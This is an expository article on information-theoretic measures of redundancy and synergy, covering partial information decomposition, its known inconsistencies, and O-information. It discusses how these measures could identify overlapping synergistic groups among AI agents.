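# Finding overlapping synergistic groups with higher-order information measures, and what they show about AI collectives

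## Shared information in groups, and what acting as a unit means

Higher-order information measures are statistics that detect dependence among three or more variables taken together. They are based on information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Neuroscientists have used such measures for about two decades, first on recordings of neurons and later on brain scans. More recently, researchers have applied them to groups of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps and often work alongside other such programs. The researchers hope to identify, from a log of what each agent did, the sets of agents that work as one. These sets may overlap, because an agent can belong to several. It is harder to determine whether such a set is also an acting unit, in which the members' joint organisation, and not only their separate conduct, produces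 and sustains what the set does. The answer depends partly on how "unit" is defined.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable, H(X), is the uncertainty an observer has about its value before looking. Its unit is the bit. The formula takes the surprise of each outcome, log₂(1/p), and averages it over the outcomes' probabilities:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Entropy measures uncertainty, and information is the reduction in uncertainty that an observation brings. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. Varley (2023), in *Information Theory for Complex Systems Scientists*, compares a fair die, with an entropy of about 2.59 bits, to a loaded die that rolls a 2 two-thirds of the time, with an entropy of about 1.7 bits. A gambler who knows about the loading is less uncertain about the next roll than one betting on a fair die.

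The same formula works for several variables at once if each combination of values counts as one outcome. Two separate fair coins have four equally likely combinations, so their joint entropy H(X,Y) is 2 bits, the sum of the two single entropies. When the joint entropy falls short of that sum, the variables constrain each other. The shortfall is their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

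Two separate tosses of a fair coin have 0 bits of mutual information, and a toss and a photograph of it have 1 bit. Mutual information is zero only when the variables are independent, so it detects any form of dependence, including curved and irregular relationships that an ordinary correlation coefficient can miss.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is what X and Y share for an observer who already knows Z:

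I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the observer knows Z. If two clerks write down the same coin toss, their notes share 1 bit, but 0 bits for an observer who saw the coin land. Knowing a third variable can also increase the shared information, as *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) points out, and the standard example uses two coins.

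### Two triplets

Toss two fair coins separately and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Let a third bit be 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. Engineers call this rule XOR, for "exclusive or". It allows four equally likely cases:

| X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain each of the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 exactly once, as with two unrelated coins. Every pair therefore has a joint entropy of 2 bits and a mutual information of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. Yet any two bits determine the third. Once X₂ is known, learning X₁ determines X₃, so I(X₁;X₃|X₂) is 1 bit.

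Cryptographers have long relied on this arrangement. Let X₁ be one bit of a message, X₂ a random key and X₃ the encrypted bit. An eavesdropper who has only X₃ learns nothing about that bit of the message, but a recipient who also has the key can read it.

Now take three copies of a single toss. Only two cases occur, 000 and 111, and three of the five figures below change:

| In bits | XOR triplet | Three copies |
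|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each variable | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information of each pair | 0 | 1 |
| The same, for an observer who knows the remaining bit | 1 | 0 |
| Joint entropy of all three | 2 | 1 |
| What X₁ and X₂ together reveal about X₃ | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the same in both columns because X₁ and X₂ together determine X₃ in both triplets. The triplets differ only in which variables provide that one bit of information. Among the copies, an observer can get it from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Redundancy is information that can be read from any one of several variables. In the XOR triplet, neither coin alone gives any of the bit, but the two together give all of it. Synergy is information that a set of variables carries jointly and that no smaller subset of them carries. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats XOR as the canonical case of synergy and classifies it by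 elimination, since a bit that neither source provides alone can be neither redundant nor unique to one source.

In *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019) calculate the same quantity for both triplets, the mutual information between two variables minus their conditional mutual information given the third. It is +1 for the copies and −1 for the XOR triplet. The sign shows whether redundancy (positive) or synergy (negative) dominates, and the O-information extends this measure to larger groups.

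Most rules mix redundancy and synergy. If AND replaces XOR, X₃ is 1 only when both coins show heads. Each coin alone then gives about 0.31 bits about X₃, and the two together give about 0.81, somewhat more than the 0.62 they give separately. Partial information decomposition splits such a total into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, where the unique part is information that only one source carries.

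Redundancy and synergy also differ in how well they withstand the loss of a variable. Suppose an observer wants to know X₃ and can see X₂ but not X₁. X₂ is enough if the variables are copies, but in the XOR triplet it gives no information about X₃ on its own. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a general trade-off in which redundancy makes a system robust, while synergy makes it efficient but fragile.

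### What a network of pairs leaves out

A common way to map a complex system is to compute the dependence between every two members, link the pairs where it is strong, and look for clusters among the links. This method finds no links in the XOR triplet, and more data would not help, because the true dependence between every pair is zero. Varley describes the missing structure as "a sort of hyper-edge", a link that joins three points at once. *The functional structure of cortical neuronal networks grown in vitro* makes the same point about neurons in a dish, where a search through pairs alone would miss such triplets.

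In real data, two variables rarely share exactly zero information, but near-zero values cause the same problem. If the first coin lands heads 60% of the time, X₂ and X₃ share about 0.03 bits, although the two coins together still determine X₃ exactly. Any threshold strict enough to keep noise out of the network would probably also remove the link between X₂ and X₃.

Redundancy produces the opposite mistake. Two agents that read the same news feed may behave alike without exchanging a message, and a pairwise network will link them. Varley states that pairwise analysis overstates interaction where information is redundant and understates it where information is synergistic. Searching for coordinated agents by similarity is therefore likely to find agents that share an input and miss agents that have divided up a task.

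There is evidence that this matters in real brain data. Varley, Pope and colleagues (2023), in *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex*, divided the cortex into 200 regions and used scans of 95 resting people. They collected 5,000 ten-region sets in which synergy outweighed redundancy, and counted how often each pair of regions appeared together. Pairs with stronger ordinary links tended to appear together less often (a rank correlation of −0.50, and −0.49 in a second group of 50 people). But a weak link is poor evidence of synergy, because two weakly linked regions may be unrelated.

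### One group each, or several

A partition divides a set into groups so that each member belongs to exactly one, as on a simple organisation chart. Many clustering methods return a partition, and the usual models of cooperative game theory assume one whenever the players do not all form a single group. Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*, drop that assumption because an agent, human or software, often splits its time or computing power among several tasks. In their example, two construction companies work together on a university campus and a hospital. One puts 75% of its resources into the hospital and the rest into the campus, while the other puts 67% into the campus and the rest into the hospital.

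An AI agent that reviews code could likewise serve on one team that prepares software releases and another that investigates security incidents. In a toy example, agent A belongs to one team with B and C and to another with D and E. In every round, A, B and D each post a fair random bit. C posts 1 when A's and B's bits differ and 0 otherwise, and E does the same for A and D. Both teams are therefore XOR triplets. A partition puts each agent in only one group. If it groups A with B and C, D and E are left as a pair whose bits are independent, so the analysis misses the second team.

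In the toy system, B, C, D and E also form a group that nobody designed. B and C together reveal A's bit, and so do D and E. Any three of the group's four bits therefore determine the fourth, even though any three by themselves look like independent coin flips. The group includes members of both teams but not A, the only agent the teams share.

Network scientists had already met the problem of forcing each item into one group. In *Uncovering the overlapping community structure of complex networks in nature and society*, Palla, Derényi and colleagues studied a network of words that people associate with one another. "Bright" belongs with words for light and words for colour, among other groups. When the researchers applied a method that allows each word only one community, "bright" stayed mostly with the light words and the colour community broke up, with "green" joining the vegetables and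 "orange" the fruits. Their own method lets a word keep all its communities, but it builds them from pairwise links, so it would still find nothing in an XOR triplet. A search for overlapping synergistic groups therefore has to look beyond pairs as well as allow overlap.

The same brain regions can be divided into separate systems and also form overlapping synergistic sets. Neuroscientists assign each of the 200 regions to one of seven standard systems. In a sample of 100,000 synergistic ten-region sets, Varley and colleagues found that every region appeared at least once and several appeared in more than 10,000 sets, over twice the average of 5,000. No set drawn from within a single system showed net synergy. The seven systems seem to group regions by what they have in common, which is close to sorting them by redundancy. Overlapping groups can also differ in kind. *Identification of functional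 information subgraphs in complex networks* (2007) describes a neuron that belonged to redundant and synergistic groups at the same time, with the redundant ones far more numerous.

### Three senses of acting as a unit

People who say that a team or a swarm of programs "acts as a unit" can mean at least three things.

People who say a group acts as a unit may mean that its members jointly carry information about an outcome that none of them carries alone. Riedl and Rosas use this idea to test claims of emergence in AI. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries such synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. This makes synergy necessary for emergence, but not necessarily sufficient. The test also requires a named outcome, and the result for the same agents can depend on which outcome is chosen.

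Acting as a unit may also mean that the group's past predicts its own future. For a single variable, this is measured by the mutual information between its past and its next state, which is zero for a series of fair coin tosses and high for a traffic light. The same measure can be applied to a group by treating the whole group as a single variable. A stricter version counts only information about the group's future that an observer could not get from the current states of its members taken one by one.

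In the remaining sense, a group acts as a unit if breaking it up changes what it does. Testing this requires an intervention, such as cutting the messages between members, replacing a member, or running the members separately. A log of past conduct is often not enough, as Pérez-Reche (2026) explains in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*. He distinguishes mechanism, the interactions that produce the data, from behaviour, which includes the statistical pattern in the data. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so observation alone cannot identify the mechanism without extra assumptions or sufficiently detailed records of the dynamics. Riedl and Rosas describe an intervention of this type inside language models, in which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disabled attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. Performance on complex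 tasks fell further when they disabled synergistic heads than when they disabled redundant ones. These heads are parts of one trained network, so the result does not directly apply to separate agents.

A group can act as a unit in one of the three senses without doing so in the others. Suppose two agents on separate machines, with no contact, each post a random bit every hour, and a bystander records whether the bits differ. Together the agents carry one bit of information about the bystander's record, but neither carries any alone. This synergy comes entirely from the bystander's choice of what to record. One hour's bits don't help predict the next hour's, and the agents have no connection that could be cut.

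If three agents each follow a fixed timetable regardless of what the others do, the group's future is perfectly predictable. Separating them changes nothing, and each agent's own past is enough to predict its part.

In another kind of group, a leader picks a random move each round and the others copy it before the round ends. Without the leader, the followers would act differently, so breaking up the group matters. But the moves are redundant because they are copies of one another, and the moves in one round don't help predict those in the next.

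A measurement can therefore show whether a group acts as a unit in one of these senses without showing whether it does in the other two. Varley and colleagues similarly caution that the statistic behind their brain results captures dependence at a single instant, with no flow from past to future, and that the synergy it detects is not necessarily causal.

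## Partial information decomposition and its limits beyond two sources

Three copies of a coin toss scored +1 and the XOR triplet −1 on a measure that subtracts synergy from redundancy. Because the measure is a difference, a system with a lot of both can score zero. With four variables, a positive score doesn't always indicate redundancy. *Partial Information Decomposition*, part of the documentation for the Python package dit, compares four copies of one bit with four bits whose sum is always even. Both sets score +1, although the copies are purely redundant and any three bits of the even-sum set look like unrelated coin flips.

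Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, attributed this kind of confusion to mixing redundancy and synergy in one number, and proposed measuring them separately. Their method, partial information decomposition (PID), takes one variable as the target and the others as sources. It splits the information that the sources carry about the target into atoms, each labeled with the sources that supply it, alone or together.

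### Two sources, four atoms

With two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target T, there are four atoms: redundancy (Red), the unique information of each source (Unq₁ and Unq₂) and synergy (Syn). Three equations connect the atoms to ordinary mutual information:

I(X₁;T) = Red + Unq₁

I(X₂;T) = Red + Unq₂

I(X₁,X₂;T) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn

The data settle the left-hand sides, but three equations cannot settle four unknowns. Rearranging them shows what is missing:

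Syn = I(X₁,X₂;T) − I(X₁;T) − I(X₂;T) + Red

Every extra bit of redundancy therefore means one more bit of synergy. Under the AND rule, each coin gives 0.31 bits about the result and the two together give 0.81. The synergy is 0.19 bits if the coins have no redundancy and 0.50 bits if all 0.31 bits are redundant. Shannon's theory doesn't determine which value is correct, so PID has to add its own redundancy function.

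In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) derive the limits on redundancy when no atom can be negative. Redundancy cannot exceed the information the weaker source carries about the target, and it must be at least I(X₁;T) + I(X₂;T) − I(X₁,X₂;T). For AND, synergy therefore lies between 0.19 and 0.50 bits. For XOR, neither coin alone carries any information about the result, so redundancy and both unique atoms are zero, and synergy is 1 bit.

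### I_min and minimum mutual information

Williams and Beer's redundancy function, I_min, looks at each value of the target separately. The information that a source A gives about one value t is

I(T=t; A) = Σ p(a|t) log₂( p(t|a) / p(t) )

where the sum runs over the values a of the source. This is the average amount by which seeing A reduces the surprise of t. I_min takes the smallest such figure among the sources for each t, and averages over the target's values:

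I_min = Σ p(t) minᵢ I(T=t; Aᵢ)

Barrett's minimum mutual information (MMI) is simpler. It defines redundancy as the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target, min{I(X₁;T), I(X₂;T)}. The source with less information about the target therefore never has any unique information, and synergy is always as large as it can be without making any atom negative.

An example from Williams and Beer, retold here with machines, shows how the two functions differ. One of three machines, A, B or C, is faulty, each with equal probability. X₁ tests machine A and X₂ tests machine B. Each test gives 0.92 bits about which machine is faulty, so MMI counts all 0.92 bits as redundant. When A or B is faulty, that machine's own test identifies it (1.58 bits), while the other test only rules out the machine it tests (0.58 bits). When C is faulty, each test rules out one machine (0.58 bits). I_min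 therefore finds 0.58 bits of redundancy, which leaves a third of a bit for each of the other three atoms.

The amount of synergy also depends on which variable is the target. The two tests have a third of a bit of synergy about which machine is faulty. If the target is instead X₁, the result of testing A, and the sources are X₂ and the identity of the faulty machine, there is no synergy, because the identity of the faulty machine alone determines X₁.

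Now suppose two agents toss separate coins, and the target is the pair of results, (X₁,X₂). The four possible pairs are equally likely, so seeing either coin raises the probability of the true pair from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit. The sources provide equal amounts of information about every outcome, so I_min and MMI both measure redundancy as 1 bit. The equations then give zero for both unique atoms and 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit for synergy.

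| In bits | Red | Unq₁ | Unq₂ | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, by I_min or MMI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty machine, by I_min | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Faulty machine, by MMI | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Two coins, target is the pair, by I_min or MMI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two coins, target is the pair, if redundancy is zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Malte Harder and colleagues objected to this result in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012). Each coin reveals a different half of the pair, so the coins provide equal amounts of information but not the same information. Harder's group proposed that when the target is the pair of sources, the sources' redundancy should equal their mutual information, a requirement now known as the identity property. The mutual information of two independent coins is zero, which gives the last row of the table.

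Some researchers reject this objection. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, point out that the four pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 could equally be called A, B, C and D. An observer who sees a 0 on the first coin rules out C and D, and one who sees a 0 on the second rules out B and D, so both can rule out D. On this view the coins share some information, and a redundancy function based on such shared exclusions gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Bertschinger and colleagues had already argued in *Shared Information* (2012) that the identity property need not hold if redundancy means what several agents all know.

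Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to partial information decomposition, and there is no consensus. Their results can differ widely even for tiny systems. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) compares nine measures on a case that works like two fire alarms. Half the time there is no fire and neither alarm sounds. The rest of the time there is a fire and exactly one alarm sounds, each equally often. Across the nine measures, synergy ranged from 0.292 to 0.689 bits and redundancy from −0.085 to 0.311 bits.

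### Antichains and the lattice

With three sources, the same information can, for example, be available from source 1 alone or from sources 2 and 3 together. Williams and Beer write this atom as {1}{23}, where each pair of braces encloses a set of sources that provides the information by itself. The sets in a label form an antichain, meaning that none contains another, because {1}{12} would be equivalent to {1}.

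A secret message makes the labels easier to read:

| Atom | Who can recover the message | One arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | Any one source | Each source has a copy |
| {1}{23} | Source 1, or sources 2 and 3 together | 1 has the message, 2 the key, 3 the encrypted text |
| {12}{13} | Source 1 with either of the others | 1 has the key, 2 and 3 each have the encrypted text |
| {12}{13}{23} | Any two sources | A secret split into three shares, of which two suffice |
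| {123} | Only all three together | The message is the XOR of three random bits |

The antichains form a lattice, an ordering in which information becomes harder to obtain towards the top. One collection lies below another if every set in the higher collection contains some set from the lower one. For three sources, {1}{2}{3} is at the bottom and {123} is at the top. An atom equals the redundancy of its collection minus all the atoms below it. In the third row of the table, sources 1 and 2 together carry the whole message, but the atom {12} is zero. Sources 1 and 3 together carry the same message, so it is already counted in the lower atom {12}{13}.

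This notation suits overlapping groups well. In the toy system of five agents, A, B and C form one XOR team and A, D and E form another. If A's bit is the target, all of the information falls into a single atom, {BC}{DE}, which identifies both teams. With B's bit as the target, the atom is {AC}{CDE}, which identifies B's own team and the undesigned group of B, C, D and E, but not the team of A, D and E. An analyst would have to try several targets to find all the groups.

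Each atom corresponds to one consistent set of answers about which groups of sources can supply the information. The number of atoms grows very fast with the number of sources, n. Matthias and colleagues give it as a Dedekind number minus two, but only 2ⁿ − 1 equations link the atoms to mutual information.

| Sources | Atoms | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
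| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 |

With six sources, the data provide 63 mutual information values, and the chosen redundancy function determines everything else about the 7.8 million atoms.

### Three bits that do not fit into two

No definition can do everything that researchers want from it. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved this for three sources and the following premises:

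- Redundancy obeys Williams and Beer's axioms. The order of the sources does not matter, a single source's redundancy is its mutual information with the target, and adding a source never increases redundancy. Adding a source that contains one already listed changes nothing.
- No atom is negative.
- The identity property holds, including for sources made up of several variables.

The proof also relies on a premise that Matthias and colleagues later made explicit, that renaming the values of a variable changes nothing.

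The sources are an XOR triplet, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and the target is all three bits, (X₁,X₂,X₃). Any two bits determine the third, so the target has 2 bits of entropy and is equivalent to any pair of sources. By the identity property, the redundancy of each pair is then its mutual information, which is zero. The lowest atoms, {1}{2}{3}, {1}{2}, {1}{3} and {2}{3}, are therefore all zero.

The pair X₂ and X₃ determines X₁, so its mutual information with X₁ is 1 bit, and by the identity property this is also their redundancy. All atoms below {1}{23} are zero, so the atom {1}{23} is 1 bit. By symmetry, {2}{13} and {3}{12} are also 1 bit each. The total redundancy at {12}{13}{23} includes these three atoms and cannot exceed the target's 2 bits. The atom {12}{13}{23} is therefore at most 2 − 3 = −1 bit, which contradicts the requirement that atoms be non-negative.

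I_min avoids the contradiction because it violates the identity property. It assigns 1 bit to {1}{2}{3} and 1 bit to {12}{13}{23}, which add up to the correct total. However, it then counts 1 bit as redundant among three sources that are pairwise independent.

Matthias and colleagues reach a contradiction from weaker premises. They need the identity property only for independent single sources, drop the rule that adding a source never increases redundancy, and cover three or more sources. Their argument is also shorter. Each of three sources has 1 bit of information about a 2-bit target, and three 1-bit pieces cannot fit into 2 bits without overlapping, so some pair must have positive redundancy. But the identity property and renaming force every pair's redundancy to be zero.

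With two sources these premises are compatible. The BROJA measure, named after its inventors' initials, satisfies them all. It assumes that a source's unique information should depend only on how each source separately relates to the target. Among all joint distributions that preserve those two relationships, it finds the one in which the sources together carry the least information about the target. Synergy is the actual joint information minus that minimum. Rauh and colleagues link the measure to decisions. If two sources have identical relationships to the target, they are equally useful for any task whose reward depends on the target, so neither has unique information.

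### A conflict that needs only two sources

The identity property is specific to PID, and a critic could simply reject it. The main theorem of Matthias and colleagues is harder to escape, since its three premises extend ordinary properties of mutual information:

- No atom is negative.
- Renaming the values of a variable changes nothing.
- Redundancy obeys a chain rule. Redundancy about a target with two parts equals redundancy about one part, plus redundancy about the other part once the first is known.

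The sources are two separate coin tosses, X₁ and X₂. The target consists of X₁ and D, where D is 1 when the tosses differ.

The second coin has no information about X₁, so the two sources share none about it. Once X₁ is known, the first coin adds no information about D, so the sources also share none about D given X₁. The total redundancy is therefore zero.

If we start with D instead, neither coin alone has any information about it, so the coins share none. Once D is known, each coin determines X₁. The first coin is X₁, and the second is enough to work out X₁ because the observer knows whether the coins differ. The coins therefore share 1 bit about X₁, and the total redundancy is 1 bit.

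Both calculations use the same target, with its parts in a different order. Reordering the parts counts as renaming, so the two answers should agree, but they differ. The three premises are jointly inconsistent, although any two of them are compatible.

Matthias and colleagues show that the contradiction remains even when atoms can be negative, if nonnegativity is replaced by two weaker conditions: a source with no information about the target shares none, and two sources that each determine the target share all of the information about it. A measure that keeps the chain rule and allows renaming must violate at least one of these conditions.

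The best-known measures make different trades. All five below allow renaming:

| Measure | No negative atoms | Chain rule | Zero redundancy for two coins when the target is the pair | Works beyond two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| BROJA | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ince's measure | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finn and Lizier's measure | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shared exclusions | No | Yes | No | Yes |

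### The same atoms with different totals

Both theorems allow that the lattice is sound and that the field has yet to settle on the right compromise. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) argue in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* that the problem is the labels themselves.

One example system has nine bits arranged in three rows. In each row, the third bit is the XOR of the other two, and the rows are independent of each other. Source 1 holds the first column, source 2 the second and source 3 the third. The target consists of the first bit of row one, the second bit of row two and the third bit of row three, so it takes one bit from each source. Source 1 can supply its target bit alone, and sources 2 and 3 can reconstruct it together, so this bit belongs in the atom {1}{23}. Likewise, the other two target bits belong in {2}{13} and {3}{12}. Each of the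 three atoms therefore contains 1 bit, for a total of 3 bits.

The second system adds the constraint that the third target bit is the XOR of the other two. Each source still holds its own target bit, and each pair of sources still determines the remaining one, so the labels and sizes of the atoms stay the same. But the target now contains only 2 bits of information. No formula that takes only the atoms as input could return 3 for the first system and 2 for the second.

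The result is less general than its title suggests, because it assumes that an analyst may assign each target bit to an atom separately. I_min gives the two systems different atom values, which still sum to the correct totals. It assigns 1 bit to {1}{2}{3} in both systems, but assigns {12}{13}{23} 2 bits in the first and 1 bit in the second. In their other paper, Lyu and colleagues state a similar theorem with explicit premises. I_min violates one of these, which is that two independent sources have zero redundancy when the target is the pair itself. The construction does show that an atom's label, on its natural reading, records which sources can supply a piece of information but not whether that piece follows from other pieces.

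### The repairs and their costs

Matthias and colleagues consider invariance under renaming the hardest premise to give up. For example, uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should not depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. They construct a measure that violates this premise, but its atoms change with the order in which one lists the target's parts, which is hard to defend in an application.

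Giving up the chain rule is more common. BROJA does so, and Rauh and colleagues show that its synergy can then decrease when the target grows. Two coins have 1 bit of synergy about their XOR. If the target also includes the coins themselves, BROJA's synergy drops to zero, because each coin now has unique information about itself. An analyst who defines a team's "outcome" to include what each member did could therefore miss synergy that a narrower definition would reveal.

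Other researchers accept negative atoms and interpret them as misinformation. The shared-exclusions measure has the most developed account. Suppose both coins land on 0, so that their XOR is 0, and each of two observers sees one coin. Their shared knowledge is that at least one coin shows 0. Only one of the three remaining combinations has an XOR of 0, so this knowledge lowers the probability of the true XOR value from 1/2 to 1/3. The redundancy is therefore log₂(2/3), or −0.585 bits. Each coin alone is uninformative about the XOR, so each must have +0.585 bits of unique information to cancel the redundancy, which leaves only 0.415 bits for synergy. The measure coherently describes what observers know in common, but it is awkward for detecting synergistic groups because it assigns more unique information than synergy to the textbook case of synergy.

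A more radical option is to change how the atoms add up. When the target is the three variables themselves, Lyu and colleagues propose counting only two of the three atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12}, arguing that all three are one symmetric contribution under different labels. This corrects the total in the XOR case from an impossible 3 bits to 2, but they know of no such rule for four or more variables. Matthias and colleagues object to changing the sums at all, because any information X₁ provides about the target is either also available from X₂ or not. Redundancy and unique information must therefore add up to I(X₁;T), and if they don't, at least one of them is mislabeled.

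Lyu and colleagues do without the lattice and define the synergy of a whole set of sources directly. They compare the real sources with an artificial version that keeps the information every smaller subset gives about the target but removes the joint pattern. By this measure, two coins have 1 bit of synergy about their XOR and none about the pair, as intuition suggests. But the measure can be negative. If both sources are the same reading of a fair coin, wrong 10% of the time, it gives −0.21 bits. This happens because the artificial version treats the two identical readings as separate ones with separate errors, which together give more information about the coin than the real sources do.

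The remaining reply is to choose a measure that suits the purpose. Matthias and colleagues cite artificial neural networks whose neurons adjust to increase a chosen PID atom, and which learn well even though the meaning of the atoms is disputed. This defence works when performance on a task can show that the measure was a good choice. Someone looking for groups among agents has no such score, because the meaning of the atoms is the finding.

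### Reading groups off the atoms

One way to look for synergistic groups among a handful of agents is to calculate the atoms and list every set of two or more agents that appears in the label of a positive atom. The list depends on the measure. If two agents toss separate coins and the target is the pair of results, the list includes them as a synergistic pair under I_min and MMI but not under BROJA. An analyst with a log of every agent's output could easily choose this kind of target, and could then mistake agents that follow their own routines and never communicate for a team.

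The length of the list is also a poor guide to how much organisation a system has. In Rauh and colleagues' system, the atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} involve three different pairs, but the system contains only one XOR rule. Overlapping groups make this worse, since every shared member creates more ways to reconstruct the same bit. With more than five or six agents, the list is impractical to obtain anyway.

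Any redundancy function whose atoms are non-negative and add up to the mutual information gives a lower bound on synergy. For two sources, synergy must be at least I(X₁,X₂;T) − I(X₁;T) − I(X₂;T). For a larger group, every atom except the top one, which is the synergy that requires all the sources, is available to some subset with one member missing. The top atom is therefore at least the information in the whole group minus the sum of what those subsets carry. If this bound is positive, the group is synergistic under every such measure. The test will miss many real groups, especially where synergy and redundancy occur together. For AND, the bound is only 0.19 bits, while I_min gives 0.50. For the two tests of the faulty machines, it is about −0.25 bits, so it does not guarantee any synergy, although I_min gives a third of a bit.

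## O-information: one number for the balance of synergy and redundancy

A full decomposition with six sources has 7.8 million atoms, and their sizes depend on a redundancy function that researchers disagree about. O-information, written Ω, avoids both problems by measuring only whether redundancy or synergy is larger in a group, and by how much, without computing the atoms. Rosas and colleagues built it in 2019 from two older measures of how strongly the members of a group depend on one another.

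### Total correlation and dual total correlation

Total correlation (TC) is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

TC = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)

TC is zero when all the variables are independent, and it rises as constraints among them exclude combinations that would otherwise occur. The individual entropies of the XOR triplet sum to 3 bits and its joint entropy is 2 bits, so its TC is 1 bit. For three copies of a coin toss, the individual entropies also sum to 3 bits, but the joint entropy is 1 bit, so the TC is 2 bits.

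Dual total correlation (DTC) starts from the joint entropy and takes away what stays uncertain about each variable for an observer who knows all the others:

DTC = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others)

In both triplets, any two bits determine the third, leaving no uncertainty about it. DTC therefore equals the joint entropy, which is 2 bits for XOR and 1 bit for the copies.

With only two variables, TC and DTC both equal the mutual information. With three or more they can differ, and O-information is the difference:

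Ω = TC − DTC

The O-information is −1 for the XOR triplet and +1 for the copies. Rosas and colleagues interpret TC as the strength of the constraints on a group, and DTC as the amount of randomness its members share. Keeping three copies identical takes two constraints, but the copies share only one coin toss. The XOR triplet has one constraint, and its members share two coin tosses.

### Copies and parity at any size

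Both triplets extend to larger groups. The three copies become n copies of one bit, and XOR becomes parity, where n − 1 bits are separate coin tosses and the last bit is chosen to make the number of 1s even.

| In bits | Joint entropy | TC | DTC | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n copies of a bit | 1 | n − 1 | 1 | n − 2 |
| n-bit parity | n − 1 | 1 | n − 1 | 2 − n |

These are the highest and lowest values that Ω can take for n bits. No other system reaches them, apart from versions that swap 0s and 1s. The four copies have an Ω of +2 and the four even-sum bits have an Ω of −2, although both scored +1 on the older difference measure.

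Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, use an equivalent form that compares the whole group with the n smaller groups that each leave out one member:

Ω = Σ TC(group without Xᵢ) − (n − 2) TC(whole group)

The factor n − 2 cancels ordinary pairwise links. If the only dependence in a group is between two members, it appears in every smaller group except the two that leave out one of the pair. The sum therefore counts it n − 2 times, and the second term subtracts the same amount. In the parity system, leaving out any member leaves the rest independent, so the sum is zero and Ω is −(n − 2). For the copies, each smaller group still has a TC of n − 2, so the sum exceeds the second term by n − 2.

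Ω also constrains how much information a pair shares, but only near its extremes. For five binary variables, Ω ranges from −3 to 3 bits. At 2.5, every pair must share at least half a bit, and at −2.5, no pair can share more than half a bit. Between −2 and 2, Ω doesn't constrain any single pair, so a group with a moderately negative Ω can contain two members that are exact copies of each other.

The sign of Ω also doesn't show how tightly a group coordinates. Liardi and colleagues prove that Ω is never negative when each variable depends directly on at most one other, in a branching structure without loops. A relay in which each agent reacts only to the previous one and a leader with any number of followers both have this structure. A strict chain of command would therefore never count as a synergistic group, even if none of its members could work without the leader. Ω is zero or negative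 when one agent instead combines the independent inputs of several others.

### Why it needs no target and no redundancy function

In a decomposition with two sources, changing the redundancy function changes redundancy and synergy by the same number of bits, so the difference between them stays the same. For the two tests of the faulty machines, the difference is 0.25 bits under both I_min and MMI, and Ω is also 0.25 bits.

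The difference between redundancy and synergy also doesn't depend on which variable is the target. If the target is the result of testing machine A, instead of the identity of the faulty machine, there is no synergy and 0.25 bits of redundancy, so the difference is the same. *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior* (2026) contrasts this equal treatment of all variables with partial information decomposition.

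For larger groups, Ω is a sum of such three-way differences. Once the variables are placed in some order, each one except the first and last contributes a term to the sum. That term is redundancy minus synergy among three items: all the variables before it, the variable itself, and all the variables after it. Rosas and colleagues show that the total is Ω for any order.

Substituting the definitions of TC and DTC gives a formula in plain entropies:

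Ω = (n − 2) H(whole group) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(group without Xᵢ)]

The O-information of n variables combines one joint entropy, n single entropies and n entropies of groups with one member missing, or 2n + 1 in all. For twenty agents that is 41 entropies, while the older difference measure, which adds and subtracts the entropies of every subset, needs more than a million. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, compare such methods and point out that this count leaves out the difficulty of estimating each entropy, which can be severe. Twenty agents that each make a yes-or-no choice can produce 1,048,576 joint patterns, and few logs are long enough to show how often each one occurs. The count also covers only one group, and a search has to examine many.

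### Spectators

When a group splits into independent parts, its Ω is the sum of the parts' Ω values. A single variable has an Ω of zero because its TC and DTC are both zero, so adding a variable that is independent of the whole group doesn't change the group's Ω.

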